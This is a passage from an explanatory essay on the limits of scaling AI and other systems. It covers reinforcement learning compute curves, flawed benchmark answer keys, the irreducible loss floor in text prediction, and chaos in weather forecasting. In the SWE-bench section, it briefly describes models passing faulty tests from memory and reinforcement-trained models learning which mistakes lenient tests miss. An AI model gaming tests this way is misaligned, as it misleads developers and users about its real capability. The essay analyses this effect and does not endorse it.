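Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how much such training can improve a model. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 of these problems out of training and regularly measured how often the model got them right.

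Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the accuracy at the start and C is the training compute. A is the upper limit that the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, B was about 1.7, which gives these values:

| Training compute, relative to M | Share of the total gain |
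|---|---|
| ¼ | 9% |
| ½ | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 8 | 97% |

Far along this curve, halving the remaining distance to the limit takes only about 1.5 times as much compute. Under the scaling laws for initial training, it can take hundreds or thousands of times as much. But the limit was well below a perfect score. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run put the limit, A, at 64.5% accuracy, and accuracy in the second half closely followed the prediction. In three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted limits varied by at most 1.5 percentage points.

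The predicted final accuracy depended heavily on the formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted an ordinary power law to the same first half, it predicted that accuracy would eventually reach 100%. When they left out more of the early results, the power law predicted 74%. The S-shaped fit gave 64.5% both times.

### Which choices move the limit

The 64.5% limit applies to one model, one set of problems and one way of training. We can infer little from it about the task ceiling, since the problems have correct answers that a better system could find. Khatri and colleagues varied many training details to find out which ones change A and which mainly change how quickly the model approaches it.

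| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Limit rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss, the rule that turns rewards into adjustments | Limit rose substantially |
| More problems in each training step | Slower at first, higher limit |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher limit |
| A much larger model | Much higher limit |
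| Less waiting between producing answers and training on them | Mostly faster |
| Different ways of averaging and rescaling the training signal | Mostly faster |

The larger model beat the small model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This comparison excludes initial training, which took more compute for the larger model.

Early results can be misleading because a method may improve quickly and then level off at a lower limit than a slower one. For example, small training batches did better than large ones at first but fell behind as training continued, so a developer who compared them only in short runs would choose the wrong size.

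Whether a choice affects the limit or the speed of training also depends on the rest of the method. After combining the best choices, the researchers reversed them one at a time. No single reversal moved the limit much, although several slowed the training. Returning to the older loss reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. Removing the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the small model but harmed the larger one. Apparently several of the improvements prevent the same kinds of instability, so removing one does little harm if the others remain.

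### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the second view with tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had many. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models found. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

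Training can make a model better with one attempt but worse with many. Suppose a base model solves question A on 30% of its attempts and question B on 1%. Training raises its success on A to 90%, but the model stops using the unusual approach that sometimes worked on B, so it never solves B. Its average accuracy with one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts at each question, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

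By contrast, Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both sides. They trained a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training most often raised accuracy with one attempt and lowered coverage with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base models rarely solved, training raised the Qwen model's accuracy with one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

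The researchers also compared how the Qwen model solved problems before and after training. For each of 240 questions, they collected 16 answers from each version and grouped them by strategy. The trained version used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search.

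This doesn't show that the strategies were new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 72% of the time. In Cheng and colleagues' theoretical account, training only changes how often the model chooses strategies it already has, and this alone can raise or lower coverage. For example, if training raises the success rate per attempt from one in 10,000 to one in 100, coverage with 1,024 attempts goes from about 10% to nearly 100% without any new strategy.

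Coverage also counts lucky guesses. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including it. A base model could therefore get some credit for problems it cannot really solve.

The dispute matters most for the limit reading. A language model gives almost every possible answer a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, even a poor model would eventually produce the right one. Under the affordable reading, making a rare success a hundred times more common may be as useful as adding an ability, because nobody will pay for 10,000 attempts at every question.

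Training on another model's solutions can make a model worse at some tasks. Cheng and colleagues also trained both models on solutions from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model then did worse on every test outside mathematics, and the smaller Qwen model did worse on many of them. They suggest that the solutions suited the smaller Qwen model better because it was more similar to the model that produced them.

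### Questions that do not respond to compute

A model's average score can rise steadily while its performance on some questions never improves. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in four tests that require models to find and interpret details in large images. They tested 26 models from five series, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and gave them the images at several sizes. They measured compute as the size of the language model multiplied by the number of tokens that represent the image.

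The main comparison followed 3,166 questions in each of the five series, which makes 15,830 trajectories. A trajectory records how one series does on one question as compute increases. In 34.1% of trajectories, accuracy averaged below 20% across all settings. Of these, 85.3% (about 29% of all trajectories) were still below 20% in the quarter of settings with the most compute.

Performance on many of these questions did change with compute, but in no consistent direction. The probability the model assigned to the right option rose by more than 0.05 in 32% of the group and fell by more than 0.05 in 28%. Only 8% to 10% of all trajectories met a stricter definition, which also requires compute to have very little effect.

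At the highest compute, the models answered questions in the inaccurate group correctly only 8.6% of the time. The questions had between two and eleven options, so random guessing would have scored at least 9%. Accuracy was this low partly because Zhao and colleagues selected the group for low accuracy. But when they selected questions using half of the settings, accuracy in the other half was still only 7% to 9%. The models seem to have favored particular wrong options. A misleading image or a wrong answer key could cause this.

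Other questions may be impossible to answer because the image no longer contains the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on images at full quality and on the same images after shrinking them to 224 pixels and enlarging them again. On one test, using more tokens per image raised accuracy from 53% to 84% at full quality, but only from 46% to 53% with the degraded images. Shrinking an image lowers the task's ceiling because it removes detail that more compute cannot restore.

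These results don't show that a third of such questions are beyond AI, because the models had to answer immediately with a single letter, without written reasoning, and much larger models exist. Longer reasoning might especially help with the reasoning questions, where 42% of trajectories were in the inaccurate group, compared with 30% for perception questions.

### Mathematics kept advancing

Whether a score has reached its limit can also depend on when it is measured. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceeded at a given amount of compute. They counted the compute for initial training but not for reinforcement learning or other later training.

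They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If it still held, about 98% of the newer models should have scored below it. On four tests of general reasoning, science, professional knowledge and solving short mysteries, the share was within two percentage points of that. The boundary for following instructions moved slightly. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary.

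The contrast was especially large for small models. The estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on a set of hard competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Larger models kept a clear lead there. One likely reason is that a small model has less room to store facts, while better training can teach it methods that work on many mathematics problems.

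Some of the progress in mathematics may come from compute that the study did not count, such as compute used for reinforcement learning. Models may also have seen test problems during training. To check for this in a 2025 mathematics competition, Zhang and colleagues compared models' scores on it with their scores on an older test. They found no clear evidence that newer models did suspiciously well, but could not rule out a modest effect.

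A flat curve for a fixed amount of compute can therefore reflect the training methods of the time. An analyst who fitted the mathematics boundary in 2024 would have found an apparent limit for small models that later models passed.

### Are logarithmic returns poor returns?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's essay on the scaling paradox, argues that the famous charts of AI progress are evidence of poor returns. His main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI showed o1's accuracy on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rising in a straight line with both training and inference compute, plotted on a logarithmic scale. This means that each gain of the same size in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor.

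If every tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points to a test score, going from 50% to 60% takes ten times the compute, and going from 50% to 90% takes 10,000 times. Ord points out that when steady gains take exponentially more compute, computer scientists usually see a sign that the problem is intractable, at least with the method in use. They expect this pattern from brute force, such as trying every possible solution. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, halving the model's error in predicting text took about a million times the compute.

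He thinks better algorithms don't change this picture much. He cites estimates that each year they cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third of what it was. Every point on the curve then takes less compute, but the curve keeps its shape. Hestness and colleagues' results for different model designs support this view.

Ord himself gives the main reply, that technical scores don't measure value. A small improvement may let a model do a job it previously couldn't, so income could grow faster than accuracy. If AI could replace a large share of human labour, even enormous costs might be worth paying. AI systems might also become good enough to find better algorithms.

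Another reply is that a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Measuring the gain by task length doesn't lower the compute bill, so this reply works only if somebody values the longer tasks enough to pay it.

Recent results are also evidence against the claim that better algorithms leave the curve's shape unchanged. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic raised the performance limit, which no amount of extra compute would have done with the old method. The rise from 3% to 94% for small models in mathematics is also hard to explain as the same curve with slightly less compute needed to reach each point.

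Progress can be fast from year to year even when each extra dollar buys little improvement. Ord cites estimates that training compute grew about fourfold each year, which, together with better algorithms, was equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in compute. If accuracy rises ten points with each tenfold increase in this effective compute, it would rise about 11 points a year. After four years, accuracy would be 43 points higher and training would use 256 times as much actual compute. A system can affordably reach a task's ceiling only if it gets there before the money, chips or electricity run out.

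### Wrong answer keys

A flawed test can also keep a score from rising while the system is still improving. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* as part of a correction of errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

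An error in a problem doesn't always make the official answer wrong. But if all of these errors had, a system that answered every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the uncorrected collection, and people might have mistaken a fault in the test for a limit of the models.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which has 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The launch score and the new one come from different sets of problems, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress exactly. Mathematics has many harder problems, and saturation means only that the ones in this tier can no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

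Software tests can be wrong in more ways than a numerical answer key. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that people had screened for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

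The audit's figure comes to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If the tests for those 82 accepted only the original programmer's solution, someone who solved all 500 correctly from the descriptions alone would usually score about 84%.

A model can score higher than that without being a better programmer. Suppose a problem asks for a new function but doesn't give its name, and the hidden tests require the name the original programmer chose. A correct solution with another name fails, but a model that saw the original code during training may use the expected name and pass.

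A hypothetical test has 100 problems, 16 of which have this fault. A careful programmer solves all 100 but passes only the 84 with fair tests. A model solves 75 of those 84 and reproduces the expected code from memory for the other 16. It scores 91, seven points more than the programmer, despite failing nine problems that the programmer solved.

Lenient tests can also inflate a score. If a model solves 80% of problems and the tests accept all its correct solutions and a quarter of its wrong ones, it scores 85%. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it rewards whatever passes. A model trained against lenient tests may learn which mistakes they miss, and its score can then keep rising after its code stops improving.

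## Predicting text: a loss that cannot reach zero

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token from the text so far, billions or trillions of times. The reasoning tests in the previous section have right answers, even where the answer key is wrong, but a writer could usually have continued a text in several ways. The ceiling for this task is therefore below perfect prediction. Unlike in arithmetic and chess, there is also no specialised program for language models to catch up with.

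The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. Training reduces the average loss over a huge amount of text. The perplexity of the protein models is the same measure on another scale, and a loss of 1.97 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

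### Why a perfect predictor still has a loss

Suppose that in some collection of text the words "a cup of" come before "tea" 75% of the time and "coffee" 25% of the time, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which. A model that gives "tea" the probability p has an average loss of

−0.75·ln(p) − 0.25·ln(1 − p)

| Probability given to "tea" | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
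| 50% | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.23 |

The best possible prediction, 75%, still has a loss of 0.56. This minimum is the conditional entropy of the next word, the uncertainty that remains when the context is known. The excess over this minimum, shown in the last column, is the reducible error. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) makes the same point about an omniscient algorithm, which knows the exact probabilities but still cannot reduce its loss to zero.

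The minimum loss depends on how much of the text the predictor is given. If an earlier sentence mentions a teapot, the next word may be almost certain to be "tea", which brings the minimum loss for that word close to zero. On average, extra context never makes the next token harder to predict. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) therefore treats each context length as having its own minimum loss, which the actual loss approaches as training continues.

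### Estimates from guessing games

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of written English long before language models existed. He had people guess the next character of a text from the characters before it. Text that is easier to guess has lower entropy. He took his results to suggest that extra context stops helping after about 100 characters.

Language models let us check this over much longer distances, because they give a full set of probabilities where a person gives one guess at a time. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used them to measure code length, the storage a text needs when compressed using the model's predictions. In many cases the code length per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, so a word early in a chapter can apparently help to predict one several pages later.

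Code length gives only an upper bound on the entropy, since a better model might compress the same text further. It doesn't show how far the entropy is below that bound.

### Fitting a floor that nobody has reached

The other way to estimate the floor is to train models of many sizes, fit a scaling law to their losses, and read off the constant E. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) did this for several kinds of data, including images and video. It interprets the fitted constant as the entropy of the data, given some assumptions about what would happen with infinite data and compute. For language, however, its main comparison shows the loss without subtracting a floor.

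The best-known figure for text comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their value for E was 1.69.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They estimated E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. One of the original researchers later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up.

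The table applies both formulas to models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself, which has 70 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Loss, original fit | Loss, revised fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two fits agree at a billion parameters, well within the range of the experiments. At a trillion parameters, the original fit predicts a loss below the revised fit's floor. Chinchilla's loss was 0.23 above the floor on the original fit and 0.16 above it on the revised one, so the revised fit leaves less room for improvement.

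A more careful fitting program doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of real training results and looked for other versions of the formula that fit the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure found. When extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, these versions differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set, in how much compute a model would need to reach a given loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But on artificial data, two versions within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

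*Skaling* (2026) explains that this happens because the data constrain E only weakly, and the other constants shift to make up for a wrong value. Its method avoids the problem by first fitting the other constants to the differences in loss between pairs of training runs, then working out E. If one run has a loss of 2.5 and another 2.2, the difference is 0.3 whatever E is. This change reduced most of the Chinchilla formula's errors in predicting larger runs.

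A formula can fit best with a floor even when the loss has none. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes networks that learn to reproduce their own input. A large enough network could do this perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible loss, but their formula fitted much worse without an irreducible term. They suspect that the input is a mixture of structured and nearly random parts. When they trained on pure random noise, making the network ten times larger cut the error by only about 9%, compared with about 45% for ordinary input. Error that falls this slowly is easy to mistake for irreducible error. Part of the fitted E for text could likewise be error that larger models would eventually remove.

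E depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens, so it is not a constant of the English language. A collection of text with more computer code or poetry would have a different E. If tokens average four characters, a floor of 1.82 nats per token is about 0.66 bits per character. Splitting the same text into tokens twice as long would roughly double the floor per token without making the text any less predictable.

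### What scale can remove, what context can remove, and what neither can

Majumdar, in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (July 2026), equated the floor with conditional entropy and divided it into two parts. Some of the uncertainty comes from information that exists but is missing from the input, such as a company's internal documents, and supplying that information lowers the floor. The rest comes from matters of taste or judgement that, according to Majumdar, have no fixed answer.

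In an invented example, an office worker ends many emails with "See you in room" and a number. The building has eight rooms, but meetings take place in only four of them, all equally often. Each day the office calendar shows that two of those four are free, and the worker picks one of the two on a whim.

| Predictor | Rooms it considers equally likely | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained model | 8 | 2.08 |
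| Perfectly trained model | 4 | 1.39 |
| Perfectly trained model with the calendar | 2 | 0.69 |

More training removes the first 0.69 of loss. Giving the model the calendar removes the next 0.69, which further training can't. The last 0.69 remains unless the worker's whims follow a pattern. In practice, a record of someone's past choices often makes their taste more predictable, so the line between missing information and pure taste is less sharp than in the theory.

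Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, divide the reducible part of the loss into three. One part remains because the model has seen too little data, and another because the model is too small to represent the pattern however much data it sees. The third comes from the model making poor use of what it has learned, which Jeon and Van Roy say they lack the theoretical tools to study. Their analysis concerns simple yes-or-no predictions, not text.

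In Majumdar's analysis, the loss exactly equals the conditional entropy plus a reducible part, so no model can average below the conditional entropy. The claim that larger models with more data converge to this floor is much less certain. It assumes that the importance of patterns in text falls off according to a power law, that patterns important to the tasks are also common in the training data, and that a network learns roughly as a much simpler statistical method called kernel regression does. Majumdar acknowledges that the second assumption can fail when the training text differs from the tasks, and that the third holds only approximately for neural networks.

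There is a simple check on this part of the theory, since it predicts the ratio of the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula:

α/β = ν / (d·(ν + 1))

Here ν measures how steeply the importance of successive patterns falls, and d is a factor that depends on the network's design. The revised fit gives a ratio of 0.95. Majumdar calls this consistent with a d of about 1 and a moderately large ν, but solving the equation with d = 1 gives a ν of about 19. The second most important pattern would then carry about 1/500,000 of the weight of the first, which is hard to believe of human language. Uncertainty in the exponents might bring ν down to about 7, but the fall would still be very steep. If d were 2, Majumdar's rough estimate for transformers, the ratio could not exceed 0.5.

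The theory also reproduces the Chinchilla formula only approximately. In the theory, the reducible loss depends on whichever is scarcer, data or parameters, whereas the Chinchilla formula adds a term for each. If both terms are 0.08, the theory gives 0.08 and Chinchilla gives 0.16. Majumdar treats the two formulas as equivalent when data and parameters are in balance because they then differ only by a constant factor. So the loss on text certainly has a floor, but the theory doesn't establish that today's methods would reach it.

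### What the last reductions in loss buy

On the revised fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, if the extra compute is divided well between parameters and data. Starting from Chinchilla, this would lower the total loss from 1.97 to 1.90, about 4%. Halving the reducible loss again would take about 2,400 times Chinchilla's compute and bring the total to 1.86. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that at large enough budgets the floor makes up almost the entire loss, so every way of dividing the compute gives nearly the same result.

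The reply is that an average does not show where the remaining error lies. A good model already predicts most tokens about as well as possible, because they are either easy or inherently unpredictable. The errors it could still correct may be concentrated in a few difficult places, such as the last line of a proof or the name of the murderer in a detective story.

Suppose that one token in every 1,000 is the conclusion of a long argument, and that an improved model raises the probability assigned to the right conclusion from 1% to 90%. The model goes from almost never completing the argument to usually completing it, and the loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.11. But the average loss over all 1,000 tokens falls by only 0.0045, or about 0.2% of Chinchilla's total loss.

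The same 0.0045 reduction in loss could also come from slightly better guesses about where writers put commas. The arithmetic shows only that a small reduction can reflect a new ability. Whether it usually does depends on how performance on particular tasks changes as general prediction improves.

The largest body of evidence on this comes from image models. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) collected results from more than 4,800 experiments at Google, with models of ten million to ten billion parameters. Each model first learned to classify a very large set of general images. The researchers then tested it on more than 20 narrower tasks, including some in medical imaging, usually after showing it only a few examples of each category.

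As accuracy on the general images rose, accuracy on most of the narrower tasks rose too, but then levelled off at points that varied by task. Several tasks stopped improving altogether within the range of the experiments. According to the fitted curves, even a model with 100% accuracy on the general images would remain well below 100% on many of the narrower tasks.

These plateaus were not the ceilings of the tasks themselves, because accuracy on the same task levelled off at different points when the models had first learned from different general collections of images. The plateau depended on how well the general training suited the task. The best model for one task could be much worse at another than that task's best model, even when the two were about equally accurate on the general images. With some training settings, Abnar and colleagues could improve performance on a narrower task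 only by making the model worse at the general one.

This is good evidence against assuming that every task improves along with general prediction. It is weaker evidence about language models, because it concerns the accuracy of image classifiers, not loss on text. In most of the tests, the researchers also left the trained network unchanged and added only a simple classifier on top, which limits how far a model can adapt. But among protein language models too, those that were better at guessing amino acids were not always better at finding contacts.

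Language models' recent scores also level off at different heights. Majumdar compared the best scores on tests of mathematics, programming, question answering and writing, and measured how close together the top five models scored. On the mathematics tests where the five scored close together, the best scores were nearly perfect. On most of the writing tests, the five scored close together but well below the maximum. Results on question answering were mixed, and scores on some of the more ambiguous tests were stuck far below perfect.

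Majumdar takes the writing scores as a sign of uncertainty that no context can remove. The scores could also reflect similar training among the top models, or judges who rarely award full marks. The comparison includes only seven writing tests and doesn't relate scores to text loss.

These results don't fully support either side. A small reduction in loss can matter a great deal for a task that depends on the few tokens where the model improved, and not at all for another task. Finding out how much the next 49-fold increase in compute will help requires measuring performance on the tasks themselves.

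### Imitating text and solving problems

The floor limits how well a system can predict what particular people wrote, but not how well it can write or which problems it can solve, because imitation rewards a model for reproducing people's mistakes as often as people make them.

Suppose one in ten people who write out 62 × 79 gets 4,858, as Qwen3-8B did, and the rest get the correct answer, 4,898. The best possible predictor of this text gives the wrong answer a probability of 10% and has a loss of 0.33. A system that gives the right answer a probability of 99.9% and the wrong one 0.1% is much better at arithmetic, but its loss is 0.69, more than twice as high.

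Text can also be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to quality. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "result", and a model that cannot predict with certainty which one will have some loss on that token, even though both programs work. Majumdar notes that the exact tokens of code have positive entropy, but that the ceiling is a perfect score if the specification is complete and any program that meets it counts as correct.

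The same reasoning applies, at least in part, to stories and essays. One of Majumdar's theorems gives a minimum failure rate for matching a reference text. This minimum depends on how many different references a single output could satisfy. Suppose the reference is a two-word title, each word is drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and the prompt gives no clue to either. If only an exact match counts, the theorem implies that any system fails at least 95% of the time. If one title would be acceptable in place of half of the million possible ones, the minimum drops to zero. A system can write a good story even if it is unlikely to write the same one as somebody else.

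Taste can still set a limit when a system has to please a particular reader. If half of the readers want a happy ending and half want a sad one, and the system cannot tell which a reader wants, it will disappoint half of them however well it writes. It could get more context by asking, but some readers won't know which ending they want until they have read the story.

Developers also stop training purely on imitation once a model has learned from enough text. Reinforcement learning rewards a proof that passes the checker, even if a person would have been unlikely to write it. A model trained this way may become worse at predicting ordinary text while it gets better at mathematics. The problems, the checker and the available compute then limit how good at mathematics it can become.

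## Weather and turbulent flow: limits set by chaos

The weather follows known physical laws, so an exact description of today's atmosphere might determine the weather a month from now. Forecasts fail much sooner because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and small measurement errors grow. Physicists call a system chaotic when small errors in its description grow exponentially.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

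In an essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger calculated how fast errors grow in a simplified game of pinball. The ball moves without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. Imagine two balls that travel towards a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *db* apart:

1. A ball whose path passes a distance *b* from the disk's centre hits the surface at an angle θ, where *b* = R sin θ.
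2. The second ball hits at a slightly different angle. The difference is *dθ* = *db* / (R cos θ).
3. The disk reflects each ball as a mirror reflects light, which doubles the difference. The two paths now separate at an angle of 2·*dθ*.
4. By the time they reach the next disk, the balls are at least 2L·*dθ* apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least (2L/R)·*db*.

Here 2L/R is 5, so each bounce makes the error at least five times larger. After 12 bounces, the error is about 244 million times larger. An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, becomes 2.4 cm, so one ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it completely. After another bounce or two, the ball could be almost anywhere on the table.

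The same reasoning applies to any system in which each step multiplies the error by a fixed factor *g*. If the initial error is ε and the largest acceptable error is T, the number of steps that someone can predict is

N = ln(T/ε) / ln(*g*)

For the pinball, with T at 2 cm, this gives:

| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
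| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision lets a predictor forecast another 4.3 bounces. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call these logarithmic returns. Longer reasoning or more copies of a system would not help, because the geometry is already simple and the predictor needs more digits of the starting position.

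The essay treats the size of an atom as a fundamental limit and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object's position and speed can both be defined. This seems too strict, since by a rough calculation the principle alone would allow about ten million times more precision for an 80-gram steel ball. The vibration of atoms in the ball and disks probably sets a limit closer to the essay's. But the exact limit hardly matters, because ten million times more precision would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

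### Why weather forecasts may have a fixed horizon

In pinball, better measurements always let us predict some more bounces. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that measuring ever smaller features of the atmosphere extends forecasts by less and less time, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in a single cloud soon affects a whole thunderstorm, then spreads more slowly to larger weather systems.

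In a made-up example, perfect knowledge of the largest weather systems allows a five-day forecast. Knowing features half that size adds three days, knowing features a quarter of that size adds 1.8, and each further halving adds 60% as much as the one before. The total approaches 5/(1 − 0.6), or 12.5 days, and no amount of detail can extend the forecast beyond that.

The limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted is usually estimated at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this estimate to a 1966 study, which found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. They also note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged. More recent studies put the limit slightly later. One found that cutting current errors in the starting conditions by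 90% would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days in the mid-latitudes. In detailed simulations, errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

Forecasts have not yet reached this horizon. Heninger and Johnson write that simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the location are more accurate. They note that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate over the decades, and guess that computing power grew exponentially while each further improvement became exponentially harder. Logarithmic returns would produce this steady improvement, though better instruments and methods must also have contributed.

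### Learned models against physical ones

Traditional weather models solve the equations of air flow on a grid that covers the Earth. Since about 2022, neural networks have learned to forecast from past weather instead. Most train on ERA5, a record of the global atmosphere that combines decades of observations with a physical model. A network such as GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats this for as many days as the forecast requires.

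These networks now beat the best physical models on many standard measures of accuracy. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, say that this advantage lasts for up to ten days and that trained networks run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Unlike in arithmetic, the learned system is both more accurate and faster than the program built from explicit rules. But the networks benefited from a physical model, which helped to produce the ERA5 data they were trained on.

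Some earlier estimates of what learning could achieve were far too pessimistic. One estimate was that forecasting from past data would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's networks learned from about 40 years. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that such estimates assumed a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today. A neural network doesn't need a close match, because it learns how the atmosphere changes and can apply what it learned in one region to another.

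Standard scores can exaggerate the advantage because they reward blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm of strength 1 will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecast that puts the storm in A has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, for an average of 1. A forecast of strength 0.5 in both towns always has an error of 0.5, so it scores better on average even though the storm will hit only one town, at full strength.

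Newer networks deal with this by producing many separate forecasts, each meant to look like real weather. GenCast, also from DeepMind, creates each forecast by starting from random noise, much as image generators do. The European forecasting centre ECMWF has built a similar system, AIFS-ENS. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite evidence that physical models still predict record-breaking extremes better than learned ones.

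### Missing butterflies

If Lorenz was right, tiny errors in an accurate model of the atmosphere should grow very fast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by running physical and learned models from slightly different starting conditions. The smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physical models, but grew slowly in the learned models, at the same rate as larger differences. Other researchers had found the same slow growth in learned models of several designs, including GenCast and Aurora, a Microsoft model trained on many kinds of atmospheric data.

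Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the cause is that the training data, ERA5, lacks small, fast features such as individual clouds. A network therefore learns the average effect of those features on large weather systems, but not how quickly those features amplify errors. This would make its forecasts more accurate but its behaviour less like the atmosphere's.

Huawei's learned model, Pangu-Weather, has separate versions that predict 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours ahead. The 24-hour version showed no rapid growth of tiny errors, and its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. The one-hour version did show rapid growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This fits the explanation, though the one-hour version also needs 24 steps to forecast one day, and each step can add a new error.

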